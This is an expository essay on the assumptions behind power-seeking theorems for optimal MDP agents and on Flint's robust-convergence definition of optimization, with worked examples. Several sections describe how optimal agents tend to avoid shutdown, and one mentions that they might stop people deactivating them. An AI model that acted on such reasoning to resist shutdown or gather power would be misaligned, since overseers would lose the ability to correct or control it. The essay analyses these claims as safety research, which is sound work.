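# What power-seeking theorems assume, and how much of it robust-convergence definitions of optimization supply

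## Two ways of describing a goal-pursuing system

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. For example, a machine built to prove theorems and a machine built to make paperclips each get more done if they keep running and have resources. AI safety researchers care about this because a machine with reason to keep running also has some reason to resist the people who want to switch it off.

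Power-seeking theorems are mathematical proofs that, under stated conditions, most goals favour actions that keep more options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. These proofs rest on assumptions about the agent, the goals it might have and its surroundings. Robust-convergence definitions of optimization count a system as optimizing if it reaches the same small set of states from many different starting points, even when something disturbs it along the way. It is an open question how many of the theorems' assumptions a system satisfies just by converging robustly.

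### Means that serve many ends

The usual formulation is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that attaining certain things would make an agent more likely to succeed "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is the simplest case. If an agent's goal extends into the future, the agent can usually do something to further it later if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. It has a similar reason to protect the goal from change, because if somebody rewrites the goal, the agent will stop working towards the original one.

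Bostrom argued that an agent would benefit from preserving itself and its goals in a wide range of cases, but not all. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular body, and an agent whose goals others can read might do better by changing them, for instance to become a partner that others will trust.

Later writers group most of these useful things together as power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that survival, resources, information and better cognition all plausibly increase an agent's ability to achieve its goals, whatever they are. The word "power" can mislead because it suggests an appetite, while the thesis is about what is useful to an agent, which need not feel anything. Bostrom objected on similar grounds to the term "basic drives", which Stephen Omohundro had used in earlier work on the same idea.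 Filing tax returns, for example, is a fairly convergent instrumental goal because it prevents trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else a person wants, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

It does conflate two claims, which Thorstad (2026) distinguishes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* as Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. The first is that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank given the chance to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about the welfare of others and the rule of law. In the power-seeking theorems, the assumption of optimality serves largely to get from the first claim to the second. An optimal agent has one goal that includes everything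 it cares about, and it takes whichever action serves that goal best, so it keeps its options open if doing so serves the goal best.

The idea of helping is also somewhat vague. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means, and that raising the probability of success is only one candidate. The theorems settle this by stipulating a number that measures how well an agent can do.

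### A robot that can enter a room or switch itself off

Goals have to be written down before they can be counted. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) does this within a Markov decision process (MDP). This is the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explain the model in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, and a small example shows all its parts.

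A hypothetical robot in a corridor can enter a room or switch itself off permanently. The room has two places to stand, a desk just inside the door and a window farther in. Once the robot enters, the door locks behind it, and it can stay where it is, move between the desk and the window, or switch itself off permanently.

This world has four states: corridor, desk, window and off. In each state the robot has certain actions, and for every state and action the model gives the probability of each possible next state. Here every action always has its intended effect, so the probabilities are all 0 or 1. In an MDP the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so a state must include everything about the past that still affects what happens next. "Off" is a terminal state, which means that no action leads out of it.

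A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action in every state. *Markov Decision Processes* (2022), a set of MIT course notes, compares it to a player's strategy in a game. Our robot has two choices in the corridor, three at the desk and three at the window, so it has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible policies, not counting those that choose actions at random.

To make some policies better than others, the model also needs a reward function, which in the theorems assigns a number to each state. Suppose each step the robot spends off is worth 0.6, each step at the desk 0, and each step at the window 1. Being at the window is the robot's goal only in the sense that its total reward is highest there, and being off earns it more than being at the desk. Sutton and Barto hypothesize that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Tarsney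 lists this assumption among the limits of the theorems, since an agent's final goal might not take the form of a sum of rewards collected moment by moment.

The last ingredient is the discount rate, written γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so the robot ranks its policies by

first reward + γ × second reward + γ² × third reward + …

If the robot switches off at once, it collects 0.6 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.6/(1 − γ). If it heads for the window, it collects 0 at the desk and then 1 at every later step, for a total of γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.5 the totals are 1.2 and 1, so the best policy is to switch off. With γ = 0.9 they are 6 and 9, so the best policy is to go to the window. The best action changes at γ = 0.6, even though the robot's goal and the building stay the same and only the weight on delayed rewards differs. Sutton and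 Barto call an agent with γ = 0 "myopic", and the agent becomes more farsighted as γ approaches 1.

In the textbook, the terminal state that ends an episode gives zero reward forever after. Turner and colleagues instead let the reward function assign any value to terminal states. This is a fair choice because it allows for goals that are best served by shutdown.

The model also separates the agent from its environment. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. This usually includes a robot's motors and sensors and the computation of its rewards, so the agent is little more than the part that chooses actions.

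### A ball in a valley

Robust-convergence definitions start instead from a dynamical system, which is a set of states and a rule for how the state changes over time. It has no actions or rewards, and describing it doesn't require specifying which part makes the choices.

A ball rolls towards the bottom of a valley full of thick mud, halving its remaining distance each second and never overshooting. From 8 metres away it goes to 4, then 2, then 1. If somebody kicks it back up to 6, it goes to 3, then 1.5. The bottom of the valley is an attractor, a state (or set of states) towards which the system tends. If the ridges lie 10 metres out on either side, every position between them belongs to the basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the ball ends up at that attractor. A ball kicked over a ridge enters a different basin and will not come back.

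Mathematicians do not agree on how to define an attractor. Milnor's *On the Concept of Attractor* (1985) compares several definitions and proposes a permissive one. This definition requires that a randomly chosen starting point have some chance of ending up in the attractor, and that no smaller closed set draw in essentially the same starting points. Many authors also require stability, meaning that a small push away from the attractor has only a small effect. Milnor does not, and he gives an example of an attractor that is not stable. A point moves around a circle in one direction and slows to a halt at one spot. It ends up there wherever it starts, but a small nudge past the spot sends it all the way round the circle before it returns.

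In another of Milnor's examples, a circle is rotated repeatedly by an angle that never returns any point exactly to its starting position. The whole circle counts as an attractor, even though it attracts nothing from outside itself. It would be odd to call this optimization, and robust-convergence definitions exclude such cases by requiring the target to be small compared with the basin, so that the system has to move into the target from most starting points.

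### Many possible agents, or one actual system

The two vocabularies are related. In the *Introduction* to the same textbook, Sutton and Barto say that they formalize reinforcement learning with ideas from dynamical systems theory. In the corridor example, once we fix the robot's policy, the model has no choices left, and the robot and building together form a dynamical system.

If the robot's policy is to enter the room, go to the window and stay there, then the window is an attractor, and its basin consists of the corridor, the desk and the window itself. The robot returns to the window if somebody carries it back to the desk, but not if somebody switches it off, because "off" lies outside the basin. If the policy is instead to switch off wherever the robot is, then "off" is the attractor, and its basin is every state in the example. The robot converges on its target under both policies,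 but from more starting points under the second.

A power-seeking theorem describes how optimal policies vary across possible goals in a given environment, not how one particular robot moves. In this building, the robot could spend the rest of its time at the desk, at the window or in "off". Assigning the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to these options in every possible order gives six reward functions. Four put the highest reward somewhere in the room, and two put it on "off". A far-sighted robot with an optimal policy therefore enters the room under four of the six goals and switches itself off under the other two.

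Both literatures use the word "most", but for different things, and this is where they are easiest to confuse. Milnor builds on an informal description of an attractor as "the set of points to which most points evolve". Here "most" refers to starting states, and the system stays the same. When Turner and colleagues prove that an action is optimal for most reward functions, they hold the environment and the starting state fixed and vary the goal. (They also define POWER, roughly how well an agent can do from a given state on average across many goals.) Showing that a system reaches its target from most starting states therefore doesn't show what most other targets would have required of it.

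### What would follow if the two met

If robust steering already met the theorems' assumptions, an observer could infer power-seeking from behaviour alone. After watching a system recover from repeated disturbances, the observer could conclude that it probably favours keeping its options open, and so will tend to avoid shutdown, without needing to know whether it has a mind or represents a goal internally.

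That would be useful, because both questions are hard. Bostrom allowed for highly intelligent systems so alien that nothing in them clearly plays the role of a belief or a desire, and suggested calling them "optimization processes". The reward that designers used to train a system is also not a safe guide to its goal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, note that reward shapes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the trained network tries to get reward, especially in situations unlike those it trained on.

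The ball is an obvious problem for this inference, because it also recovers from pushes, yet nobody expects it to keep its options open. If the inference is sound for some robustly converging systems but absurd for the ball, at least one of the theorems' assumptions must hold for those systems and fail for the ball.

In their power-seeking theorems, Turner and colleagues assume that the agent is optimal, meaning it follows the best possible policy for its reward function. Turner and Tadepalli replace this with retargetability, which is roughly the condition that changing a system's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Claims about "most goals" also need a rule for counting goals. Both papers count the versions of a goal produced by shuffling which states get which values, a collection they call the goal's orbit. The environment must also have a certain symmetry, so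 that the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another. The main result about shutdown also assumes that the agent is far-sighted, with a discount rate of 1.

Researchers disagree about how widely the conclusion applies if one of these assumptions is weakened. Turner and colleagues expected their key conclusions to generalize beyond optimal policies, but cautioned that they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner and Tadepalli hold that retargetability is enough, which would extend the conclusion to many systems that are far from optimal. Thorstad thinks counting shuffled goals is little help in predicting what an agent will do, because the agent acts on the goal it has. Tarsney takes a middle position and sees some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may have rather little predictive value, because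 one often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney expects the claim to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

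## What the theorems about optimal policies assume and prove

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the main idea of the power-seeking theorems with the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze and dies on touching a ghost. Suppose a ghost is just to the player's left, so going left means dying. Going right lets the player survive and end the game at either a cherry or an apple. Suppose also that the game has only these three endings and that only the ending matters. We can then ignore the game's usual score and give the endings utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order, which produces six goals.

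| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |

Two of the six orderings favour death and four favour staying alive, the same split as for the corridor robot. Any three different numbers would give the same result. Each goal that favours death has two counterparts that favour survival, which we get by swapping death's utility with the cherry's or with the apple's.

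This count is nearly trivial, but it already assumes that the player always gets the ending it values most and that nothing before the ending matters. It includes each ordering once, even if nobody would ever build a player with that goal. It also assumes that the player can reach the cherry and the apple as reliably as the ghost. Turner and colleagues work out when a similar count holds for an agent that can do anything possible in a finite MDP, including wandering forever without settling on an ending.

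### Options as patterns of visits

The running example is a small world with eight states. From the start, the agent can step straight into a terminal state, go left or go right. Going left takes it through an entrance state to two states, L1 and L2. It can stay at L1 indefinitely, but from L2 it has to go back to L1. Going right takes it through another entrance state to R1 and R2, and it can stay at either or move between them. Once the agent leaves the start, it can't return.

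The agent seems to have more options on the right than on the left, and fewest in the terminal state. To make this precise, Turner and colleagues treat an option as a whole future, not just a next move. They describe each policy by its visit distribution, which is the discounted time the agent spends in each state, where a visit after t steps counts as γ^t. With γ = 0.5, an agent that stays at L1 spends 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 units of discounted time there. An agent that starts at L1 and alternates between L1 and L2 spends 4/3 units at L1 and 2/3 at L2. The total is 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, so policies differ only in how they divide it among the states.

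To find a policy's total reward, we multiply the discounted time it spends in each state by that state's reward and add the results. The visit distributions depend only on the environment and the rewards only on the goal, so we can hold the environment fixed and vary the goal. The agent's options at a state are all the visit distributions it can produce from there with a fixed, non-random policy. It has one option at the terminal state, two at L1 (stay or alternate) and three at R1 (stay, alternate, or move to R2 and stay).

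An option is non-dominated if some reward function and discount rate make it strictly better than every other option. Alternating between L1 and L2 is non-dominated, because an agent whose only reward is at L2 can do no better than keep going back there. Alternating between R1 and R2 is never strictly best, because the agent can do at least as well by staying at whichever has the higher reward, or at either if the rewards are equal.

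### How much an agent can do from a state

Turner and colleagues adopt a philosophical account on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The best total reward available from a state measures how well an agent can achieve one goal from there, so they average it over many goals. Their formula is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best policy earns from state s, and R(s) is the initial reward for being in s. The average is over reward functions drawn from some probability distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The discount weights on the remaining rewards sum to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Dividing by this sum gives an average reward per time step, so if every reward lies between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

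Suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1. The terminal state then has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent gets only one draw. R1 has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws, because the agent can stay at whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward. L1 is in between, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), because the agent can be at L2 only every other step. As γ approaches 1, this falls to 7/12, halfway between the other two values.

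In a deterministic world, an older measure called empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach in a chosen number of steps. The number of steps is arbitrary, whereas POWER uses the agent's own discount rate.

POWER also differs by at most 1 − γ between two states if the agent can move from either one to the other in one step with certainty and rewards lie between 0 and 1. For γ = 0.99, that is 0.01. A single step can therefore greatly reduce a far-sighted agent's POWER only if the agent cannot immediately undo it, as with shutdown.

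However, the ranking depends on the distribution as well as the graph. If the distribution always puts the reward on the terminal state, that state has the highest POWER. A general theorem therefore has to be about how many distributions produce the ranking.

### "Most" as a vote

In the eight-state world, a reward function worth 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere has an orbit of eight shuffled versions, one for each state. Turner and colleagues extend the idea to distributions over reward functions, since we may not know what goal an agent has. The results also cover a known goal, which is a distribution that gives one reward function a probability of 1. The uniform, independent distribution treats every state alike, so shuffling leaves it unchanged and its orbit has one member.

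Two quantities that depend on the distribution, such as the POWER of R1 and the POWER of L1, can be compared within each orbit. The first is at least as great as the second "for most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members make the first larger as make the second larger. Members that make the two equal don't count either way. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of each orbit, which the first quantity must win or tie.

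The claim that going right is at least as likely to be optimal as going left "for most" reward functions allows a tie within an orbit, although "most" ordinarily means more than half. Consider the orbit of eight reward functions that each reward a single state. Three reward a state on the right, three reward a state on the left, and the other two reward the start or the terminal state, which gives no reason to prefer either direction. Going right from the start is therefore better for three of the reward functions, and going left is better for another three.

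### Why the side with more options cannot lose

The proofs depend on one set of options containing a copy of another. Set B contains a copy of set A if some involution turns every option in A into an option in B. An involution is a relabelling that swaps some states in pairs and leaves the rest alone. In the eight-state world, we can swap L1 with R1 and L2 with R2. Staying at L1 becomes staying at R1, and alternating on the left becomes alternating on the right. The options at R1 therefore contain a copy of those at L1, plus the extra option of moving to R2 and staying there.

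Call the smaller set of options A and the larger one B. For a reward function R, let a(R) be the most the agent can earn using A, and b(R) the most it can earn using B. Let φR be the reward function after the swap. Each copied option earns under φR exactly what the original earned under R. B may contain better options besides the copies, so

a(R) ≤ b(φR), for every reward function R.

Now suppose some R favours A, so that b(R) < a(R). We can apply the same inequality to φR. Swapping twice gives back R, so a(φR) ≤ b(R). Putting these together,

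a(φR) ≤ b(R) < a(R) ≤ b(φR).

So φR favours B. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so each reward function that favours A has its own counterpart in the same orbit that favours B. At least as many reward functions in the orbit therefore favour B as favour A. The same argument works for POWER, with averages in place of single totals.

The argument depends on optimality only because a(R) and b(R) are maxima. Adding options to a set can't lower the value of the best one, but it could lower the value obtained by an agent that sometimes chooses badly. Turner and Tadepalli later found a condition that doesn't require a maximum.

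An optimal action has to beat every alternative, not just one rival, so to prove an action optimal, the swap must leave the other alternatives unchanged. The theorems below have extra conditions to ensure this.

The same pairing explains the strict versions of the theorems. Each adds a condition under which the reverse claim fails, so B wins outright in at least one orbit. For example, if L2 and R2 are the only rewarded states and their rewards are equal, going right is better because the agent can stay at R2 but has to keep leaving L2. Swapping left and right leaves this reward function unchanged, so the swap produces no reward function favoring left to cancel it, and right wins the whole orbit. The strict version does not imply an outright win in every orbit, since the orbit of single-state rewards is still a tie. The proofs do establish an outright win whenever the rewards are independent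 draws from the same continuous, bounded distribution.

Even a strict result doesn't show how much more often the larger side is favored. In Pac-Man it is favored twice as often, but these theorems guarantee only that it is favored at least as often as the smaller side. Turner and colleagues asked whether a million different swaps would produce a stronger tendency than one, and Turner and Tadepalli later proved that several suitable swaps guarantee a larger majority.

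The comparisons also hold only in pairs. For most distributions the terminal state has no more POWER than L1, and for most distributions L1 has no more than R1. It doesn't follow that most distributions rank all three in that order, because the two majorities may not contain the same members of the orbit.

### What holds at every discount rate

Two of the results apply whether the agent is short-sighted or far-sighted. The first, Turner and colleagues' Proposition 6.6, compares two states. If the options at state s contain a copy of the non-dominated options at state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions with bounded rewards, at every discount rate γ from 0 to 1. The strict version also requires s to have a non-dominated option outside that copy, and it holds for γ strictly between 0 and 1. R1 meets both conditions relative to L1.

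Proposition 6.9 is about two actions, a and a′, available in the same state. Its main condition is that the options beginning with a contain a copy of the options beginning with a′. There are two conclusions, each with a condition of its own:

- If the agent can't return to its present state after taking a′, then a leads on average to at least as much POWER as a′, for most distributions with bounded rewards.
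- If the agent can get from its present state to the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those actions there (or an action with identical effects), then a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′, for most distributions of any kind.

Both conclusions hold at every discount rate. Their strict versions again require γ to be strictly between 0 and 1, and at least one non-dominated option that begins with action *a* must fall outside the copy. At γ = 0, only the reward in the next state counts, so later options don't affect the agent's choice.

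The corridor robot meets all of these conditions, with a as entering the room and a′ as switching off. If we swap the labels "desk" and "off", the future in which the robot switches off becomes the future in which it enters and stays at the desk. The robot can't return to the corridor from "off", and it has no third action in the corridor. Entering also gives it the extra option of going on to the window. Entering the room therefore tends to be optimal, and tends to lead to more POWER, at any discount rate. Turner and colleagues give a more practical example of a robot that has to cross a room containing a vase. Breaking the vase strictly reduces what the robot can do later, so the proposition suggests that optimal policies tend not to break it straight away.

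They also say that the symmetries these propositions need are hard to satisfy. The copied options have to match at every time step. In the eight-state world, the agent can enter the terminal state in one step and stay there, but to go right it must first pass through the entrance, where it can't stay. No relabelling turns a future that settles after one step into one that settles after two, so Proposition 6.9 does not apply to the choice between going right and shutting down, even in this small example.

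### What holds only for average reward

Timing stops mattering if the agent's goal is only to maximize its average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues treat this as the case γ = 1, which they define by taking limits as γ approaches 1. They replace visit distributions with recurrent state distributions, which record the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. Six of these distributions are possible from the start of the eight-state world. The agent can end up staying in the terminal state, L1, R1 or R2, or it can split its time equally between L1 and L2 or between R1 and R2. Only the split between R1 and R2 is dominated.

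Proposition 6.12 is the long-run counterpart of the result about states. If the long-run patterns available from s contain a copy of the non-dominated ones available from s′, then for most distributions with bounded rewards, s has at least as much POWER as s′ at γ = 1. The result is strict if s has a non-dominated pattern outside the copy.

Theorem 6.13 concerns where optimal agents end up. Take two sets of long-run patterns available from the agent's present state, D and D′, and suppose that

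- D contains a copy of D′, and
- no state that the agent visits in a pattern from D or D′ also appears in any non-dominated pattern outside the two sets.

Then, for most reward distributions, D is at least as likely as D′ to contain a pattern that maximizes average reward. The result is strict if D contains a non-dominated pattern outside the copy. The second condition lets the swap rearrange D and D′ without affecting anything else the agent might do.

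The result about shutdown, Corollary 6.14, has conditions that are much easier to meet. It requires only two different states that the agent can reach with certainty and then stay in forever, and the rest of the environment can have any structure. Call one of these states x. For most reward distributions, the patterns other than staying in x are at least as likely to include an optimal one as staying in x is to be optimal. If there is a third such state, the result is strict. The proof swaps x with the other state. The set D′ contains only the pattern of staying in x, and D contains all the rest, so there are no other patterns for the swap to affect.

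The corollary implies that the agent tends to avoid shutdown if shutdown is modeled as a terminal state x. An agent that enters x can never leave, so it has to avoid x altogether to end up anywhere else. If the agent can leave x, the corollary implies only that it tends not to stay there forever. For example, a robot might still pause in the middle of a room on its way elsewhere.

If the player goes left and dies in full Pac-Man, it can no longer reach thousands of long-run patterns. Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal policies tend not to die immediately, even though most of the reward functions they count don't resemble the game's score. They expect Theorem 6.13 to cover many other environments because real layouts are often repetitive. For example, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its long-run patterns divide into three matching sets, one for each room.

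These results are exact only at γ = 1. POWER varies continuously with the discount rate, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1 also does so at rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to connect their results about which patterns are optimal at γ = 1 with optimality at rates just below 1.

### When seeking POWER is a detour

Optimal agents do not necessarily tend to move towards states with more POWER. Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that an earlier version of the theory made it easy to assume that they do. The blog post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* corrects this with the example of a student choosing between schools. College leads to either of two careers. Trade school leads to a third career, but the student can also go on to college afterwards. Trade school therefore leaves all three careers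 open, while going straight to college leaves only two.

If only careers carry reward, and each is equally likely to be the best one, the student should go straight to college two times out of three, because trade school would only cause a delay. Trade school gives the student more power, but skipping it is better for most goals. Turner and colleagues include a small environment of this kind in their paper. When rewards are uniform and independent, one state has a POWER of 3/4 and the other has 2/3, but going to the more powerful state is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

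POWER averages how well the agent can do, while the probability of being optimal depends on how often an action comes out best. Thorstad summarizes the theory as showing that states with more options tend to be optimal because they have more power. Turner and colleagues prove the results about power and optimality separately, under separate conditions, and the second does not follow from the first. Both hold when the agent chooses between two actions that lead to entirely separate sets of long-run patterns, and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible, and being shut down for good is usually irreversible.

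### What the proofs leave open

The proofs cover finite MDPs in which the agent observes the full state. Most real tasks are only partly observable, and Turner and colleagues leave these, along with suboptimal policies, to later work. The proofs also require the two sets of options to match exactly. If transition probabilities differ slightly between the two sides of the environment, there may be no exact match, and the paper has no theorem for approximate ones.

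Optimality here assumes full knowledge of how the environment works. An appendix to the paper notes that some policy chooses the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. It also describes an agent choosing between two branches, one of which leads to two outcomes the agent knows how to reach. The other leads to three outcomes, but reaching two of them requires finding single actions among an astronomical number of useless ones. The second branch has at least as much POWER for most distributions, but the first gives this agent more practical control. The appendix therefore also defines a version of POWER based on the policies an agent actually knows about.

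Resource acquisition is a bigger gap between these theorems and Bostrom's thesis, which covers resources as well as survival. None of the theorems mentions resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they say they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking policies disempower others. Their discussion still suggests that agents maximizing average reward would generally stop us from deactivating them if they could. That follows only if the environment gives the agent a way to stop us and the other conditions hold, because the model treats people as part of the environment.

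A vote within an orbit also counts every version of a goal equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions are more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They argue that it may still be hard to find a version that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, but they don't prove this. Turner later became much more critical of how the theory applies to AI. In a May 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier blog post about the results, Turner called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", and said it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

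### The assumptions

The theorems about optimal policies all rest on the first five assumptions below. The last two vary from one result to another.

1. The agent is optimal, which requires it to know how the environment works and to find the best plan however hard that is.
2. The agent's goal is a reward function that assigns a number to each state, and terminal states can have any value.
3. Goals count by orbit. Every distinct member has one vote, and "most" means that no orbit votes the other way.
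4. The environment is a finite MDP. The agent always observes the full state, and the transition probabilities don't change.
5. The environment has an exact symmetry. Some involution turns the relevant options on one side into options on the other, and a strict result requires a further useful option on the larger side.
6. The alternatives are suitably separate. To show that an action leads to more POWER, Proposition 6.9 requires that the agent can't return after taking the rival action. To show that the action is more often optimal, it requires that the agent has no other route to the states beyond the two actions. Theorem 6.13 requires that the patterns it compares share no states with other useful patterns. For the result about shutdown, "off" must be a terminal state, and the agent must be able to reach at least one other state with certainty and stay there (at least two for the strict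 version).
7. The agent is far-sighted enough. Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 hold at any discount rate, with γ strictly between 0 and 1 for their strict versions. Proposition 6.12, Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14, which includes the general result about shutdown, require γ = 1.

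## What robust-convergence definitions of optimization require

The power-seeking theorems start with an agent that picks the best of its options, whereas Alex Flint's essay *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) starts with a physical system left to run. Flint calls it an optimizing system if it tends to move into a small set of configurations (the target set) from anywhere in a larger set (the basin of attraction), and keeps moving toward the same target set despite disturbances along the way. The system includes everything involved, so for a house under construction it includes the builders and their food as well as the bricks.

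Flint gives the definition in words. For a system that changes in discrete steps, we can write it with five ingredients:

- a state space X, which contains every configuration the system could be in
- dynamics f, a rule that gives the next state f(x) for each state x
- a basin B, which is some part of X
- a target set T inside B
- a class of perturbations, each of which moves the system from its present state x to another state p(x)

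The system is then an optimizing system with target set T if it meets three conditions:

1. From every x in B, applying f repeatedly brings the system into T and keeps it there.
2. T is much smaller than B.
3. The system still ends up in T if a perturbation from the class interrupts it.

The first condition is stricter than Flint's wording, which mentions only a tendency. One reader of the essay complained that it doesn't explain what "evolving towards" a target involves. If getting closer is enough, we need a way to measure distance from the target. Requiring the system to arrive and stay avoids the need for a distance measure. But the ball in the muddy valley never quite reaches the bottom, so it then qualifies only if T is a small region around the bottom.

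### A program that recovers from tampering

Flint's first example is a program that computes the square root of 2 by gradient descent, which means stepping downhill repeatedly on a function whose lowest point is the answer. The function is (x² − 2)², and its slope at x is 4x(x² − 2). At each step the program subtracts a fixed fraction of the slope from its current estimate. With a fraction of 0.05 and a first estimate of 1, the estimates run 1, 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410 and so on towards 1.41421…

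Suppose somebody now opens a debugger and overwrites the estimate with 2. The next step brings it to 1.2, and from there the program goes through the same estimates as before, so it takes longer but arrives at the same answer. Most software does not recover this way. Overwriting a variable in a busy web server is likely to crash the server or make it send the wrong page.

The basin is smaller than the one Flint gives, which includes every number the computer can represent. With these settings, any starting estimate between 0 and about 2.6 converges to √2. But −1 converges to −√2, 0 never moves because the slope there is zero, and 10 goes to −186, then to more than a million, and diverges. The program still qualifies as an optimizing system with a smaller basin, but someone who disturbed it only slightly would never find where the basin ends.

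### Balls, robots and trees

The ball in a valley is also an optimizing system, though it stops being one if somebody turns the ball into a cube.

Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The ball can start from the same places and ends up in the same place, but the system can now overcome more disturbances. For example, the robot can lift the ball over a barrier built across the slope. Flint concludes that optimization comes in degrees, with the ball alone near the weak end. The robot also makes the system vulnerable to small changes, few of which would keep the ball alone from reaching the bottom. Flipping a single bit in the robot's memory might stop it working, and reversing a sign in its code might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead.

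In Flint's tree example, a sealed region 100 metres across in each direction contains soil, air and one tree. The target set is every arrangement of the atoms in which the tree is as large as the soil, the air and its own biology allow. There are a great many such arrangements, but they are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of the same atoms. The basin is every arrangement that contains a viable tree, including one that is still a seed. If somebody cuts off a branch, the tree ends up with a different shape but still grows to full size. This tree even grows back after being cut through at the base of its trunk.

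### Systems that are supposed to fail

Flint argues that a capped bottle of water, a satellite and a billiard table are not optimizing systems. Daniel Filan used the bottle as a counterexample to definitions that would count a bottle cap as an optimizer because it keeps water molecules in a small region. Flint excludes the bottle because its basin is no larger than its target set. The water is already inside, and a molecule placed outside does not tend to go back in.

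One reader objected that this depends on where Flint chose to draw the basin, and imagined a cap that lets molecules into the bottle but not out. In a sealed room, all the water would eventually collect in that bottle. This example seems to help Flint, because if we define the basin as every state from which the system reaches the target, the one-way cap produces an optimizing system and the ordinary cap doesn't, which seems right.

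The satellite is less clear. If somebody nudges it, it moves to a new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one. But the same reader pointed out that atmospheric drag gradually slows a satellite, so that from many different orbits it ends up as wreckage on the ground. With wreckage as the target, the satellite is an optimizing system in the same way as the ball. We therefore have to specify a target set before we can say whether a system is optimizing. (Flint is also inconsistent here, and later gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a system that has settled into its target set.)

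Flint seems wrong to conclude that the billiard balls have no target set. Flint's reason is that moving one ball while they are all bouncing around changes where they come to rest. But friction always brings them to rest somewhere, and if a state includes the balls' velocities, the states in which every ball is still are a minute fraction of all the states. We can't reject this target set for having many members, because the tree's target set also has many, and the definition doesn't exclude a target for being dull.

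### Three ways to compare optimizing systems

One of Flint's three measures is robustness, which is how many ways, and how much, we can disturb a system without changing where it is heading. A self-driving car may still reach its destination if somebody moves it to another part of the road, but not if they alter critical parts of its code.

Duality is how far we can separate the part of a system that optimizes from the part it acts on. When a robot moves a vase, the robot is the engine and the vase is the object. Such a system can often cope with large changes to the vase but only small changes to the robot. This is a rough guide at best, since a well-built AI system might keep working after losing one of its servers.

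A tree doesn't divide up this way. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it isn't something inside the sealed region that makes this tree grow. DNA can't do anything without the rest of the cell, and changing it in a few cells hardly affects the tree.

Flint gives a similar answer to another of Filan's puzzles, which asks whether the liver is an optimizer of income, since people can't earn money without one. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that the liver is a necessary part of it, as a fuel pump is of a moving car. On this view, it is a mistake to expect one part to be the real optimizer.

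The third measure is physical retargetability, meaning whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target set while leaving it an optimizing system. Changing a few memory registers can make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but no comparable change makes a ball roll to a different place. The tree is in between, because giving it leaves of another shape would mean changing the DNA in all its cells at once. One reader gave the example of a heating system, which we can retarget by turning the dial up or by tampering with the sensor so that it reads too low. Turner and Tadepalli's parametric retargetability is a different condition, about how a system's choices vary across the settings of a parameter.

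A system must be somewhat robust to count as an optimizing system, but it doesn't need duality or physical retargetability. The ball qualifies even though a tiny change can't retarget it.

### Earlier and rival accounts

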